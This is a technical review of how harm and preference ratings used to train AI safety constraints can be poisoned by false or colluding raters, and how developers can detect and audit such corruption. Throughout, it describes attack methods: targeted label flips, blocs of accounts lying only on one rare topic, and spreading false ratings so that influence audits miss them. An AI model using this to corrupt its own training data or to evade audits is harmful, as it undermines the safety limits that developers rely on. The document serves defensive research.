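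The developer also has to guess how many labels are false. The guarantee fails if the guess is too low, and the method discards honest data if it is too high. In further tests, Yang and colleagues found that at smaller attack budgets the defense could do more damage than it prevented. With harm ratings, trimming by possible effect might also remove many of the pairs that teach a model to refuse, because a plain refusal and detailed dangerous instructions differ about as much as two responses can. These results come from linear models with 384 features, apart from preliminary tests on small nonlinear ones.

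In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) aim for a stricter kind of robustness, in which a label's influence falls to zero as the label becomes more implausible. They prove that DPO, rDPO, Dr. DPO and two other variants lack this property, then propose Hölder-DPO, a loss that has it. At its default setting, Hölder-DPO multiplies a false label's influence by the square of the probability the model gives that label, so a label with a probability of 10% keeps a hundredth of its influence.

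The Hölder-DPO experiments used only random flips, at rates of up to 40%. At 40%, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Hölder-DPO beat the reference responses in 63% of GPT-4's comparisons, against 58% for ordinary DPO. The theory assumes that flipped labels are very improbable under the true preferences. Flipping borderline labels violates that assumption, because if honest raters split 55 to 45, the flipped label still has a probability of 45%. And if false labels dominate a rare topic, the honest labels may become the improbable ones there. Yang and colleagues didn't include Hölder-DPO in their comparison, so how well it resists targeted flips remains unknown.

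Fujisawa and colleagues also used their method to clean HH-RLHF and estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Removing the suspect pairs improved every training method they tried. They found that many of the removed pairs came from harmful prompts where both responses gave information, so raters had no good answer to choose. Those labels are noisy, but they are among the few that record which of two harmful answers is worse.

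### When false raters outnumber honest ones

All of these methods need most of the data to be honest, which may not be true in a small subgroup. An attacker's 40 accounts would make up 4% of a pool of 1,000, but would outnumber 20 honest harm raters two to one.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show that a developer can recover good ratings when only a share α of raters is reliable, if the developer or somebody the developer trusts also rates a few randomly chosen items. The corruption rate is then 1 − α, and α can be well below one half. The other raters can collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave.

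The method assumes that honest raters broadly agree on how items rank, so they should form one large cluster. If a fraction α of the accounts are honest, there can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size. With 20 honest raters among 60 accounts, that means at most three clusters. The developer compares each with the trusted ratings and picks the best match.

Finding the clusters is the hard part, because two raters may never have judged the same item. The algorithm therefore estimates each rater's top items, under a constraint that favors estimates in which many raters have similar top items. It also fixes the number of top items per rater. Without that limit, a false rater could gain influence by giving the highest possible score to half of all items when honest raters give it to only a tenth.

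The number of trusted ratings needed doesn't grow with the size of the rater pool. Suppose two clusters of raters disagree on some items, and the trusted person sides with the honest cluster on 80% of them. If the trusted person rates 15 of these items, they will side with the honest cluster on a majority of them 99.6% of the time, whether the clusters have 20 members or 20,000.

The formal guarantee is far more demanding for the ordinary raters. Let β be the share of items to select and t the acceptable loss in their average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the method needs

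1/(βt²) trusted ratings and 1/(βα³t⁴) ratings from each rater

If β and t are both 0.1 and α is one third, that means 1,000 trusted ratings and 2.7 million from each rater. Each rater must also supply more ratings if there are more items than raters, as there are in every safety dataset described earlier. Steinhardt and colleagues think their figure for ordinary raters is higher than necessary, but the number of trusted ratings is close to the minimum for some values of α and β.

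No algorithm could do without the trusted ratings, because the two-worlds argument applies here too. Suppose the 20 honest raters call response A harmful and response B safe. Twenty false accounts can reverse the labels on these and every other item while matching the honest raters' error rate and spread of opinion. Any method that uses only the ratings then has to guess which cluster is honest. If honest raters were a majority, it could choose the larger cluster.

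A narrow attack can still get through because the guarantee concerns average quality, which false raters barely lower if they are honest about everything except one rare topic. If they differ from the honest cluster on 1% of items, the developer would need trusted ratings on about 1,500 randomly chosen items to include 15 disputed ones. Selecting disputed items directly would take far fewer ratings, but the paper's proof doesn't cover that method. The trusted person should also rate last, as the paper's procedure requires, so that attackers can't adjust their ratings in response.

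The method assumes that honest raters' errors are independent and that, when the trusted person considers one item much better than another, each honest rater also tends to rate it higher. Some raters may be harsher than others, and the agreement can be weak. In the paper's example, raters who match the trusted person's judgment only 60% of the time still qualify. These assumptions are less restrictive than requiring known answers for every test question.

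The method doesn't allow for honest people who rank harms differently. A minority that sees an insult where the trusted person sees none would form its own cluster and lose the comparison, just as a bloc of false accounts would. The method also shifts the power to define harm from whoever controls the most accounts to whoever supplies the trusted ratings, so an attacker who gained control of that one person would not need the other accounts.

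## Telling a false rater from an honest dissenter

Suppose 10 of the 60 accounts in a harm subgroup rate a phrase as harmful and the other 50 rate it as safe. A filter that removes raters for disagreeing with the majority would remove the 10 whether one attacker controls them or they belong to the only members who recognize the phrase as an insult. If the ratings are sincere, the developer loses input from the people the constraint was meant to protect.

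### What disagreement can reveal

In HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts, three raters labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines where those raters disagreed. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they split only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive. That share isn't surprising by itself, since people tend to confuse neighboring categories. The words that raters highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence of why they disagreed. In 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels for these posts, the two raters had more than half of their highlighted words in common, so they had apparently noticed the same thing but applied different thresholds for hate speech.

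With three raters per post, one careless person can produce a two-to-one split, so we can't tell from the study how much of the dissent was carefully thought out. A false rater could also highlight the right words and then choose the wrong label.

Keeping the dissenting labels didn't improve accuracy in this study. A language model trained on majority labels was right on about 80% of the posts raters agreed on and 58% of the posts they disputed. Accuracy on disputed posts stayed at 58% when the model was trained on the proportion of raters who chose each label, and fell to 55% when it had a separate output for each rater. But measuring accuracy requires one correct label per post, which a disputed post may not have.

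Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured the behavior of the trained models instead. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale. They used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. The table shows the average change in toxicity compared with the untrained models.

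| Handling of disagreement | Rated responses available | Change in toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every rating | 1,761 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | Up to 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | About 260 | −0.039 |

Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so requiring full consensus left very little data, which alone could explain the last row. Averaging and majority voting are a fairer comparison, because both reduce each response's ratings to one. Averaging did clearly better than majority voting and nearly as well as keeping every rating. A single objection among three raters changes the average but not the majority vote. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

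The experiment had no deliberate attackers, but the methods that preserved dissent would have preserved attackers' ratings too. With three raters and a five-point scale, one rater can move the average by up to 1.33 points.

### Filters based on agreement

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three filters that score raters by their labels and remove the lowest scorers. One ranks raters by their average kappa (agreement beyond chance) with the other raters. CrowdTruth also measures agreement, but penalizes disagreement less on ambiguous items. MACE estimates how often each rater gives the true answer instead of guessing. The test data came from the smaller *DICES Dataset* pool, including the 19 excluded raters, and from a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of whom the survey's researchers had excluded.

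On the DICES data, kappa and MACE classified raters better than keeping every rater did, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of the pool, and they did best at 2–4%. On the survey, none of the filters beat keeping every rater. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average labels away from those of the legitimate raters, because the filters were discarding people with unusual opinions.

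These filters work best against people who answer at random. Most of the excluded raters had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. If most items are safe, someone who always answers "safe" agrees with the majority more often than a thoughtful rater does. An attacker who wants a permissive model could therefore score well on agreement. When the researchers simulated raters who always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed to identify them on both datasets, while MACE identified them perfectly on DICES but failed on the survey. Some of the raters originally excluded may also have been honest.

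Researchers still use agreement filters. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), eight people labeled the stance of each Reddit submission, and the researchers removed as malicious anyone who matched the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time. A person choosing at random among "for", "against" and "neither" would match about a third of the time, so the filter mainly removes people who do worse than guessing. It probably keeps most dissenters, but it also keeps anyone who always picks "neither", the most common label.

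Another approach is to let each group have its own correct answer. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) models each rater as giving their group's answer with some probability and otherwise following a personal habit, such as clicking the first option. The method estimates the groups' answers and the raters' reliability together. The researchers simulated 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, with five ratings per item. The reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which assumes a single correct answer.

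However, the simulated bad raters answered at random. If several false accounts joined the minority and voted together, the method could treat their answer as the group's and rate the honest members as unreliable. Each item had only one minority rating on average, so many items would have few honest minority ratings to counter the false ones.

The approach also needs groups that explain the disagreement. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that some disagreement about toxicity doesn't correspond to any possible grouping of the raters. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harm of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in the ratings, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. So a rater's profile is a poor guide to how an honest person with that profile would answer.

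### How much a consistency filter can change

Ghafouri and colleagues used the PluriHarms ratings to study a different filter, which compares each rater's ratings with that rater's other ratings instead of with the majority's. They report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the 18.6% of verdicts mentioned earlier and moved average ratings by over 13 points out of 100, but the details in their appendix support smaller effects.

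The researchers split the raters at the median level of inconsistency. They repeatedly drew five people from one half and compared their majority verdict with that of five people drawn from the whole pool. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts with the consistent half and for 11 with the inconsistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these, but removing the inconsistent raters changes only the 17, or about 11%. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so removing one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

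That is still a large change from a step that is supposed to remove noise. Consistent raters judged the prompts more harmful, so a developer who applied this filter would probably tighten the safety constraint without changing its official limit. The effect should be weaker on ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose divisive prompts and drew 64% of them from the middle of the harm scale. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether filtering improves a trained model. They also studied the conversations that Kirk and colleagues collected, but the flipped verdicts come only from PluriHarms.

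The filter's definition of inconsistency is also questionable. For each theme, such as child harm, the filter divides the variance of a person's ratings by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings on random prompts. Someone who rates mild child-harm prompts at 20 and severe ones at 95 can therefore look inconsistent, while someone who rates them all at 90 looks perfectly consistent despite paying less attention.

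### Repeated and linked questions

A more direct test of consistency is to show a rater the same item twice. In Kirk and colleagues' data, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges a share q of items carefully and guesses on the rest. The chance of getting the same answer twice is

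1/2 + q(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for careful people changing their minds. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats 95% of answers, someone who guesses half the time repeats 72.5%, and someone who always guesses repeats 50%. The majority's opinion doesn't appear in the formula, so a dissenter with steady views does as well as anyone.

Comparing raters' labels with an expert's is less efficient. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per rater to judge reliably how careful the rater was. Many of the comparisons were close calls, on which even a careful rater often disagrees with an expert.

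Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, and giving each rater at least 15 to 20 repeats. Repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 rating budget. Repeats identify raters who aren't reading, but a false rater can tell the same lie twice. The repeats may also miss the topic the rater lies about. If an attacker targets a topic that makes up 1% of items, there is an 82% chance that 20 randomly chosen repeats include none on that topic.

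A developer can also check consistency with linked questions, which are harder to answer from memory. It can reword a prompt, or check that someone who ranks A as more harmful than B, and B as more harmful than C, also ranks A above C. One PluriHarms rater gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two similar requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points, so honest people fail this test fairly often. A false rater who follows a simple rule, such as calling everything on a topic safe, would pass it.

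Developers can also ask raters to review their own labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses this to separate stable interpretations from slips. A rater who labels a sarcastic remark offensive and later confirms the label probably holds that view, while one who withdraws it probably made a mistake. This gives dissenters some protection, because developers can correct slips and keep minority opinions. It would not identify an attacker, who would confirm the false labels.

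### Questions with known answers

Developers can also mix in golden questions, whose answers they already know. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend questions that have a clear answer and look like ordinary items. They use a reward model to find the pairs with the most predictable preferences, and suggest that experts then check the selection. In most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model matched the human label more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs where its confidence was highest. The expert check matters because a reward model trained on corrupted ratings could assign high confidence to a false answer.

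In a test with 90 raters, these questions separated accurate from inaccurate raters better than items with an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". Raters can easily spot an instruction and pay attention only to that item.

The researchers suggest using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions. Their theory explains why a handful isn't enough. Suppose a rater earns a bonus for passing. If the rater's effort were fixed, the chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially with the number of questions, n. But a more precise test also lets the rater reduce their effort until they are only just above the pass mark. The company's loss from being unable to observe effort therefore shrinks only in proportion to

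1/√(n log n)

Increasing the number of questions from 25 to 100 cuts that loss by a factor of about 2.4. In the related paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues show that a bonus that rises steadily with the score does better than a pass mark, and that the bonus's loss is proportional to 1/n.

Both results concern lazy raters, but a false rater can work hard, answer every clear question correctly, and lie only where reasonable people disagree. Golden questions can't expose such a rater, however many developers use. Developers also need to avoid treating the majority's opinion as a known answer. A question about whether a phrase is insulting can serve as a golden question only if the people the phrase might insult agree on the answer.

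*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a version that needs no answer key. Two models, one known to be better, respond to the same prompt, and the ratings of users who often prefer the weaker model's response get less weight. This method too catches carelessness, but an attacker could pass by choosing sensibly on every subject except the targeted one.

### Paying for honest effort

When there is no answer key, a developer can use peer prediction, which pays raters according to how their answers relate to other people's. Paying for simple agreement rewards copying the majority, so *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses comparisons with a third response instead. If response A is better than B, a third response C should beat B more often than it beats A. A rater who prefers A to B therefore earns a bonus of 1 if a second rater prefers C to B, and pays a penalty of 1 if a third rater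 prefers C to A. If C beats B 70% of the time and A 50% of the time, the honest answer earns 0.2 on average and the opposite answer loses 0.2.

Under the paper's assumptions, honesty pays best as long as others are honest. Real payment rules can weaken this incentive, for example by giving a bonus only above a certain score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) find in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that no earlier scheme keeps honesty optimal under all such rules without strong assumptions. They propose a scheme that does so for yes-or-no judgments.

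Collusion is a harder problem. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that in a large class of these schemes, raters can't earn more by being honest than by all agreeing to swap the labels. If all raters called safe responses harmful and harmful ones safe, their answers would match each other just as well. A smaller bloc has less power. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) shows that one scheme for rewarding accurate classifiers still favors honesty when attackers make up less than half the participants, provided the honest ones are accurate enough. An attacker with 10 of 60 accounts would be below that limit, but one with 40 of 60 would not.

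All these guarantees also depend on what raters want. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) points out that this field generally assumes people gain only from the payment and don't care how their answers are used. That describes most raters, including lazy ones, but someone who rates to change a model would accept losing a bonus to do it. Honest dissenters may lose the bonus too, because a person who knows that others see no insult can expect to earn less by reporting one.

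### Signs of coordination

One person running several accounts may leave traces that show only when the accounts are compared. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) derives the pattern of agreement to expect among honest raters whose errors are independent. For example, if two such raters each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, they should agree on 68% of the questions and both be wrong on 4%. If one of them gives the same answers from two accounts, those accounts will agree on every question and both be wrong on 20%.

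Sincere people with a shared view also agree more often than they would if their answers were independent, so the developer has to look at which answers match. Matching errors on clear questions are much better evidence of a single operator than matching opinions on contested ones, because a common background can explain why ten people call the same phrase an insult but not why all ten mislabel the same harmless cake recipe.

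Regularly starting and stopping together can be further evidence that accounts are coordinated. Colleagues on the same shift may do that too, so a developer would want support from something unrelated, such as an identity or device check. An attacker can avoid most of these signs by making the accounts differ in everything except the target topic, though this takes more work per account. Signs of coordination also won't expose an attacker who needs only one account.

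### Deciding what to do with a flagged rater

Suppose 5 of 50 raters are false, and a test flags 80% of false raters and 10% of honest ones. On average, it will flag 4 false raters and 4.5 honest ones, so a flagged rater is slightly more likely to be honest than false.

Removing everyone flagged would still lower the share of false raters in the pool from 10% to about 2.4%. The harm depends on who the 4.5 wrongly flagged honest raters are. If nine of the honest raters hold a minority view and the test measures agreement, all 4.5 could come from those nine, and the pool would lose half of that minority.

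If a second test had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were independent, it would flag 3.2 of the 4 false raters and 0.45 of the 4.5 honest ones that the first test flagged. About 88% of the raters who failed both tests would then be false. Two tests based on agreement wouldn't have independent errors, because they would mostly flag the same dissenters. Golden questions and a search for shared mistakes wouldn't either, since both depend on raters getting clear items wrong. Account records would be a better second source of evidence.

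Even then, about one in eight of the people who failed both tests would be honest, so a flag should lead to a review rather than automatic removal. Ghafouri and colleagues also advise reviewing raters' answers before excluding anyone. A staffing firm could do the review and knows the account's history, but it may want to protect its contract. The training team may prefer raters whose labels make the model look more helpful. A small panel would be safer, with at least one member from outside the training team and one whom the affected group trusts. The panel would gain some power over what counts as harm, so it should record its reasons.

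The developer should tell a flagged rater what kind of problem the test found, show them some of the disputed labels, and let them explain those labels to someone who didn't make the decision to flag them. The developer can do this without revealing which items were tests. A written explanation proves little, because an attacker can prepare one. A live conversation is more informative when several accounts are under suspicion, because ten sincere dissenters can each give their own reasons, while one person running ten accounts would have to pass as ten people.

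While it reviews disputed ratings, the developer can leave them out of training but still pay for the finished work, unless it has evidence of fraud such as duplicate accounts. This way, a wrong flag does less harm to the rater. A fair procedure might also make it easier to reject bad work. *Brexit Means Brexit* reports that many requesters on Amazon Mechanical Turk avoid rejecting bad work because they fear retaliation on review sites, which lets dishonest workers keep high approval ratings.

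Finally, developers should keep the ratings they remove. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that had both the excluded raters' answers and enough ratings per item to study. Without those answers, nobody can check whether a filter removed attackers or a minority. If the panel can't reach a decision, the developer can use the saved ratings to train the cost model with and without the disputed labels. If the limit barely differs between the two versions, keeping the disputed labels carries little risk.

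## Auditing the data that defines a constraint

Even when no test has flagged a rater, a developer can compare cost models trained with and without certain labels to see how much of a safety limit depends on a few accounts. This comparison is the core of the six-step audit below. Researchers have tested most of the methods separately, often for other purposes, so the stopping rules are proposals rather than established thresholds. Someone outside the training team should apply them, and if a result stops a release, the release should wait until someone has explained or fixed the problem.

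| Step | What the auditor needs | What the auditor computes | Result that should stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Records | A log of every rating and who gave it | Share of harm ratings with a known rater; mismatches between log and training set | Unexplained ratings could move responses across the limit |
| 2. Concentration | The log, sorted by topic, vendor and subgroup | Effective number of raters; fewest accounts that could reverse each topic's verdict | One account or vendor could reverse a verdict, and nobody independent has checked it |
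| 3. Refitting | Suspected clusters of accounts; held-out responses | Responses that change sides when a rater or cluster is left out | A cluster moves far more responses than random groups of the same size |
| 4. Tracing | A small trusted set on the affected topic | Influence of each rating, added up by rater | A few accounts cause the shift, with no innocent explanation |
| 5. Re-rating | Independent raters who can't see the old labels | Corrections among suspicious, borderline and random items | Corrections run mostly in one direction or reverse a topic's verdict |
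| 6. Final test | Trusted prompts the raters never saw | Rates of harmful answers and needless refusals, by topic | Any topic misses a limit fixed in advance |

### Keeping track of who rated what

Standard training code discards the information an auditor needs most. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, notes that the usual method pools everyone's preferences and drops the rater's identity. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that the surviving data usually include prompts, responses and labels, often timestamps, and sometimes rater IDs. Detailed logs of which tasks went to which rater are often missing.

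The developer therefore needs a separate log from the start of the project. Each row should give the rating, a stable code for the account, the vendor, the time, any subgroup the rater claimed to belong to, and how the system assigned the item. It should also record later changes to the label and the version of the guidelines in use. An auditor can't call a label wrong without knowing what the rater was supposed to do. As in Anthropic's red-team project, the harm raters for HH-RLHF had no explicit guidelines, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset.

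The auditor rebuilds the training set from this log and compares it with the one actually used. A label that changed after the rater submitted it may have been legitimately corrected, but someone with access to the files could also have tampered with it. In later steps, the auditor can treat all ratings with no known source as if they came from one hostile account. If leaving them out moves responses across the limit, the auditor can't clear the dataset, whatever the rest of the audit finds.

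### Finding topics that depend on one source

A subgroup can have an adequate effective number of raters overall and still depend on one person for a rare topic, so the auditor should calculate concentration for each topic. Suppose a topic has 160 "harmful" labels and 140 "safe" ones. An account that supplied 11 of the "harmful" labels, less than 4% of the total, could have reversed the majority by labeling those items "safe" instead.

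Vendors need the same check. If one staffing firm supplies every rater, as in Safe RLHF, that firm could reverse any verdict. The data may still be good, but the people who re-rate items in step 5 must come from outside that firm.

Raters at one firm may also make similar errors because they share instructions, schedules and managers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk estimate the effect with a formula from survey research:

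number of independent raters ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of raters, m is the number in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between raters in the same cluster. With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, the result is only 48. A harm subgroup of 60 people at two firms of equal size would count as about 15. Nobody has measured ρ for RLHF raters, so these figures are illustrations. This number also measures something different from the effective number based on workloads, which can be high even when everyone shares the same bias.

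### Leaving out one account at a time

The next step is to refit the cost model, leaving out one rater at a time, and count the held-out responses that cross the limit. This invented dataset shows how that check can fail. Nine honest raters (A to I) and three false accounts (X, Y and Z) each label one example of each of five kinds of response. The false accounts label all three kinds of fraud advice safe and everything else honestly.

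As in the earlier example of 20 raters, the score for each kind of response is log(h/s), where h and s are the numbers of "harmful" and "safe" labels for that kind. A response passes if its score is zero or less. The held-out set contains 100 new responses, 20 of each kind.

| Kind of response | Honest raters who call it harmful | Score with all 12 accounts | Score without X | Score without X, Y and Z |
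| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card fraud | A, B, C, D, E | −0.34 | −0.18 | 0.22 |
| Fake invoices | E, F, G, H, I | −0.34 | −0.18 | 0.22 |
| Phishing messages | A, C, E, G, I | −0.34 | −0.18 | 0.22 |
| Weapon instructions | All nine | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Cake recipes | None | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The last two rows show only the verdict, because unanimous labels would give an infinite score.

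Leaving out any one account changes no verdicts, so a one-at-a-time audit finds nothing. When X is left out, the ratings from Y and Z are still enough to keep the verdict unchanged. Leaving out all three false accounts moves 60 of the 100 held-out responses to the harmful side. Ranking accounts by how far they move the scores would also point to the wrong person. Leaving out E, an honest rater who called all the fraud advice harmful, moves each fraud score by 0.22, while leaving out X moves it by only 0.15.

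The honest raters are so evenly split that removing other groups can change verdicts too. Of the 220 possible groups of three among the 12 accounts, 85 change at least one verdict when removed. Removing a group moves about 10 held-out responses on average, and only removing X, Y and Z moves 60. An auditor who found that removing a cluster moved 20 responses would have little reason for alarm without more evidence.

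A subgroup of 60 accounts contains about 75 billion groups of ten, so the auditor can't refit the model without each one and has to choose clusters on other grounds, such as a shared device, vendor, sign-up date or pattern of mistakes on clear items. Matching opinions aren't enough, because honest raters can agree too. In the invented dataset, A and C also gave identical answers throughout, as did three other pairs of honest raters. The auditor should also fix the list of clusters before seeing their effects, because a search through billions of groups will always find one that looks influential.

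### Searching for the most influential group

Statisticians have studied the same problem for single data points. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) calls it masking when one outlier hides the effect of another, and *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) examines why methods that rank points individually miss influential groups.

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with a line fitted to five points. A method that removes points one at a time starts with the point that has the most influence by itself. But the three points whose joint removal changes the slope most don't include that point, so the method can't find them.

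For a line through centered data, they give the exact change in slope when a set of points is removed:

change in slope = (sum of x · r over removed points) / (sum of x² over remaining points)

where x is a point's position and r is its distance above or below the original line. Removing points takes away their own pull, which is the numerator. It also leaves less data to hold the line in place, so the denominator shrinks and any remaining imbalance has more effect.

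Their algorithm finds the best group of a given size without trying every group:

1. Guess the largest possible change, η.
2. Give every point the score x · r + η · x², and select the points with the highest scores.
3. Calculate the actual change from removing those points, use it as the new η, and repeat until the selection stops changing.

Checking every group of 10 among 100 points would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second per group, while the algorithm needs only a few passes through the data. Because both sums are additive, an auditor could first add up each rater's points and then search for groups of raters rather than groups of points. But the guarantee covers only a single slope, so for a neural cost model the method could only suggest groups to test by refitting.

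Refitting is feasible because harm subgroups are small. A pool of 70 people requires 70 refits, plus one for each suspected cluster. But two training runs on identical data can differ by chance, so the auditor should repeat the important comparisons and leave out randomly chosen raters with similar workloads as a baseline.

### Tracing a shift to individual ratings

If a cluster moves the limit, the next task is to find the ratings responsible. Influence functions estimate each rating's effect from a single trained model, without refitting it. For a rating i, the formula is

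influence of i = −(gradient of the trusted loss)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of rating i's loss)

The trusted loss measures the model's errors on a small set of reliable labels. Its gradient gives the direction of change in the model's weights that would increase those errors. The last term shows how rating i affects the weights, and H describes how strongly the rest of the data holds them in place. A positive result means that counting the rating more heavily would increase the errors, so the rating looks suspicious.

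In the invented dataset, the estimated effect of leaving out X is 0.14 for each fraud score, close to the actual 0.15. Adding the estimates for X, Y and Z gives 0.43, but refitting without all three shows an actual effect of 0.56. Influence functions can rank individual ratings well and still underestimate the combined effect of a group.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the method on reward models. Using 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, they flipped 6.56% of labels to imitate a preference for longer answers and 4.17% to imitate a preference for flattering or agreeable ones. The trusted sets contained pairs in which people had chosen the shorter or less flattering answer.

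The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Length bias | Flattery bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Model's uncertainty | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance to nearest trusted pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |
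| Distance from the trusted set as a whole | 0.576 | 0.560 |

Influence functions also caught more flipped pairs than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same rate of false alarms, although GPT-4o came close on length bias. But false alarms are still a problem, because to catch 80% of the length-biased pairs, the method also has to flag about a third of the unflipped pairs. It would flag about 790 flipped pairs and 4,700 others, so only one flagged pair in seven would be flipped.

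Counting the flagged labels for each rater should help. If a false rater lied about 40 items on a topic and those lies are as easy to detect, the method would flag about 32 of that rater's labels, compared with 13 for a typical honest rater. Min and colleagues didn't test this, and an honest rater with an unusual but consistent view could also get many flags.

They also applied the method to the original HH-RLHF labels. People judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. Some of the remaining mislabeled pairs may reflect other errors, because the researchers looked only for length bias.

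The choice of trusted set largely determines what the method can find. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough for good results, but the AUC for bias detection fell to 0.620 when the trusted set came from a different dataset. An auditor who suspects fraud advice needs trusted labels about fraud, and an auditor with no suspected topic may not know which trusted set to build. Step 3 can help, because the responses that change sides show where to look.

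After finding suspicious ratings, the auditor should remove them and refit the model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* does this for chatbot leaderboards. Removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. In both votes, the second-place model had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Refitting confirms every change the method reports, but the method can miss others.

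### How well tracing finds harmful data

Other experiments show why auditors should inspect examples with high influence scores rather than delete them. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to unrelated test questions were then harmful or otherwise misaligned. Removing the most influential 20% of examples lowered the rate to 40%, while removing a random 20% barely changed it. Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

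The scores were informative, but a model trained only on low-influence examples still became misaligned. Scores calculated from one model also worked less well for another, so an auditor should calculate them on the actual cost model. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 versions for each comparison to separate real effects from chance.

The best method also depends on the data. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that a method based on a model's internal concepts was better than ordinary influence functions at finding misaligned training data. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that influential examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the property the researchers were looking for.

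Researchers have tried tracing on deliberately poisoned examples, though not on ratings. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which covers models that summarize documents, the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores included 87–89% of the poisoned ones, and the top 10% included 71–73%. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), 5% of a set of instructions contained hidden triggers. Gradient-based methods, which include influence functions, did poorly because the poisoned and clean examples were so similar, but a method based on the model's internal representations found nearly all the poisoned examples.

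An attacker may also try to fool the audit. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) tampered with influence scores for simple classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) describes two ways for data sellers to earn more by making their contributions look more valuable. A dishonest rater would instead want to look unimportant, and could try to do so by spreading false ratings across several accounts.

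### Comparing each rating with its neighbors

Data Shapley, named after a 1953 method for dividing a team's winnings, values a record by adding it to many subsets of the data and averaging how much the model improves. In principle this reduces masking, because some subsets leave out a false rater's accomplices. The exact calculation requires retraining the model for every possible subset, which is impossible for a large dataset.

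*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by putting records in a language model's prompt. For each preference pair, the method finds the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. It measures the probability the model assigns to the recorded preference, first without an example and then with one of these neighbors as an example. If the neighbors greatly lower that probability, the pair's label may contradict theirs. An unusually large increase is also suspicious, because it usually means the model assigned the label a very low probability to begin with.

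They applied this to all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, which took about 10 hours on one A100 GPU. They flagged the 8,500 most extreme records, or 5.3%, and paired each with the neighbor that contradicted it most. Gemini 3.1 Pro, used as arbitrator, confirmed a contradiction in 41% of these pairs. It judged the flagged record to be at fault in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for randomly chosen records. Some of the errors were safety inversions, in which a rater preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal.

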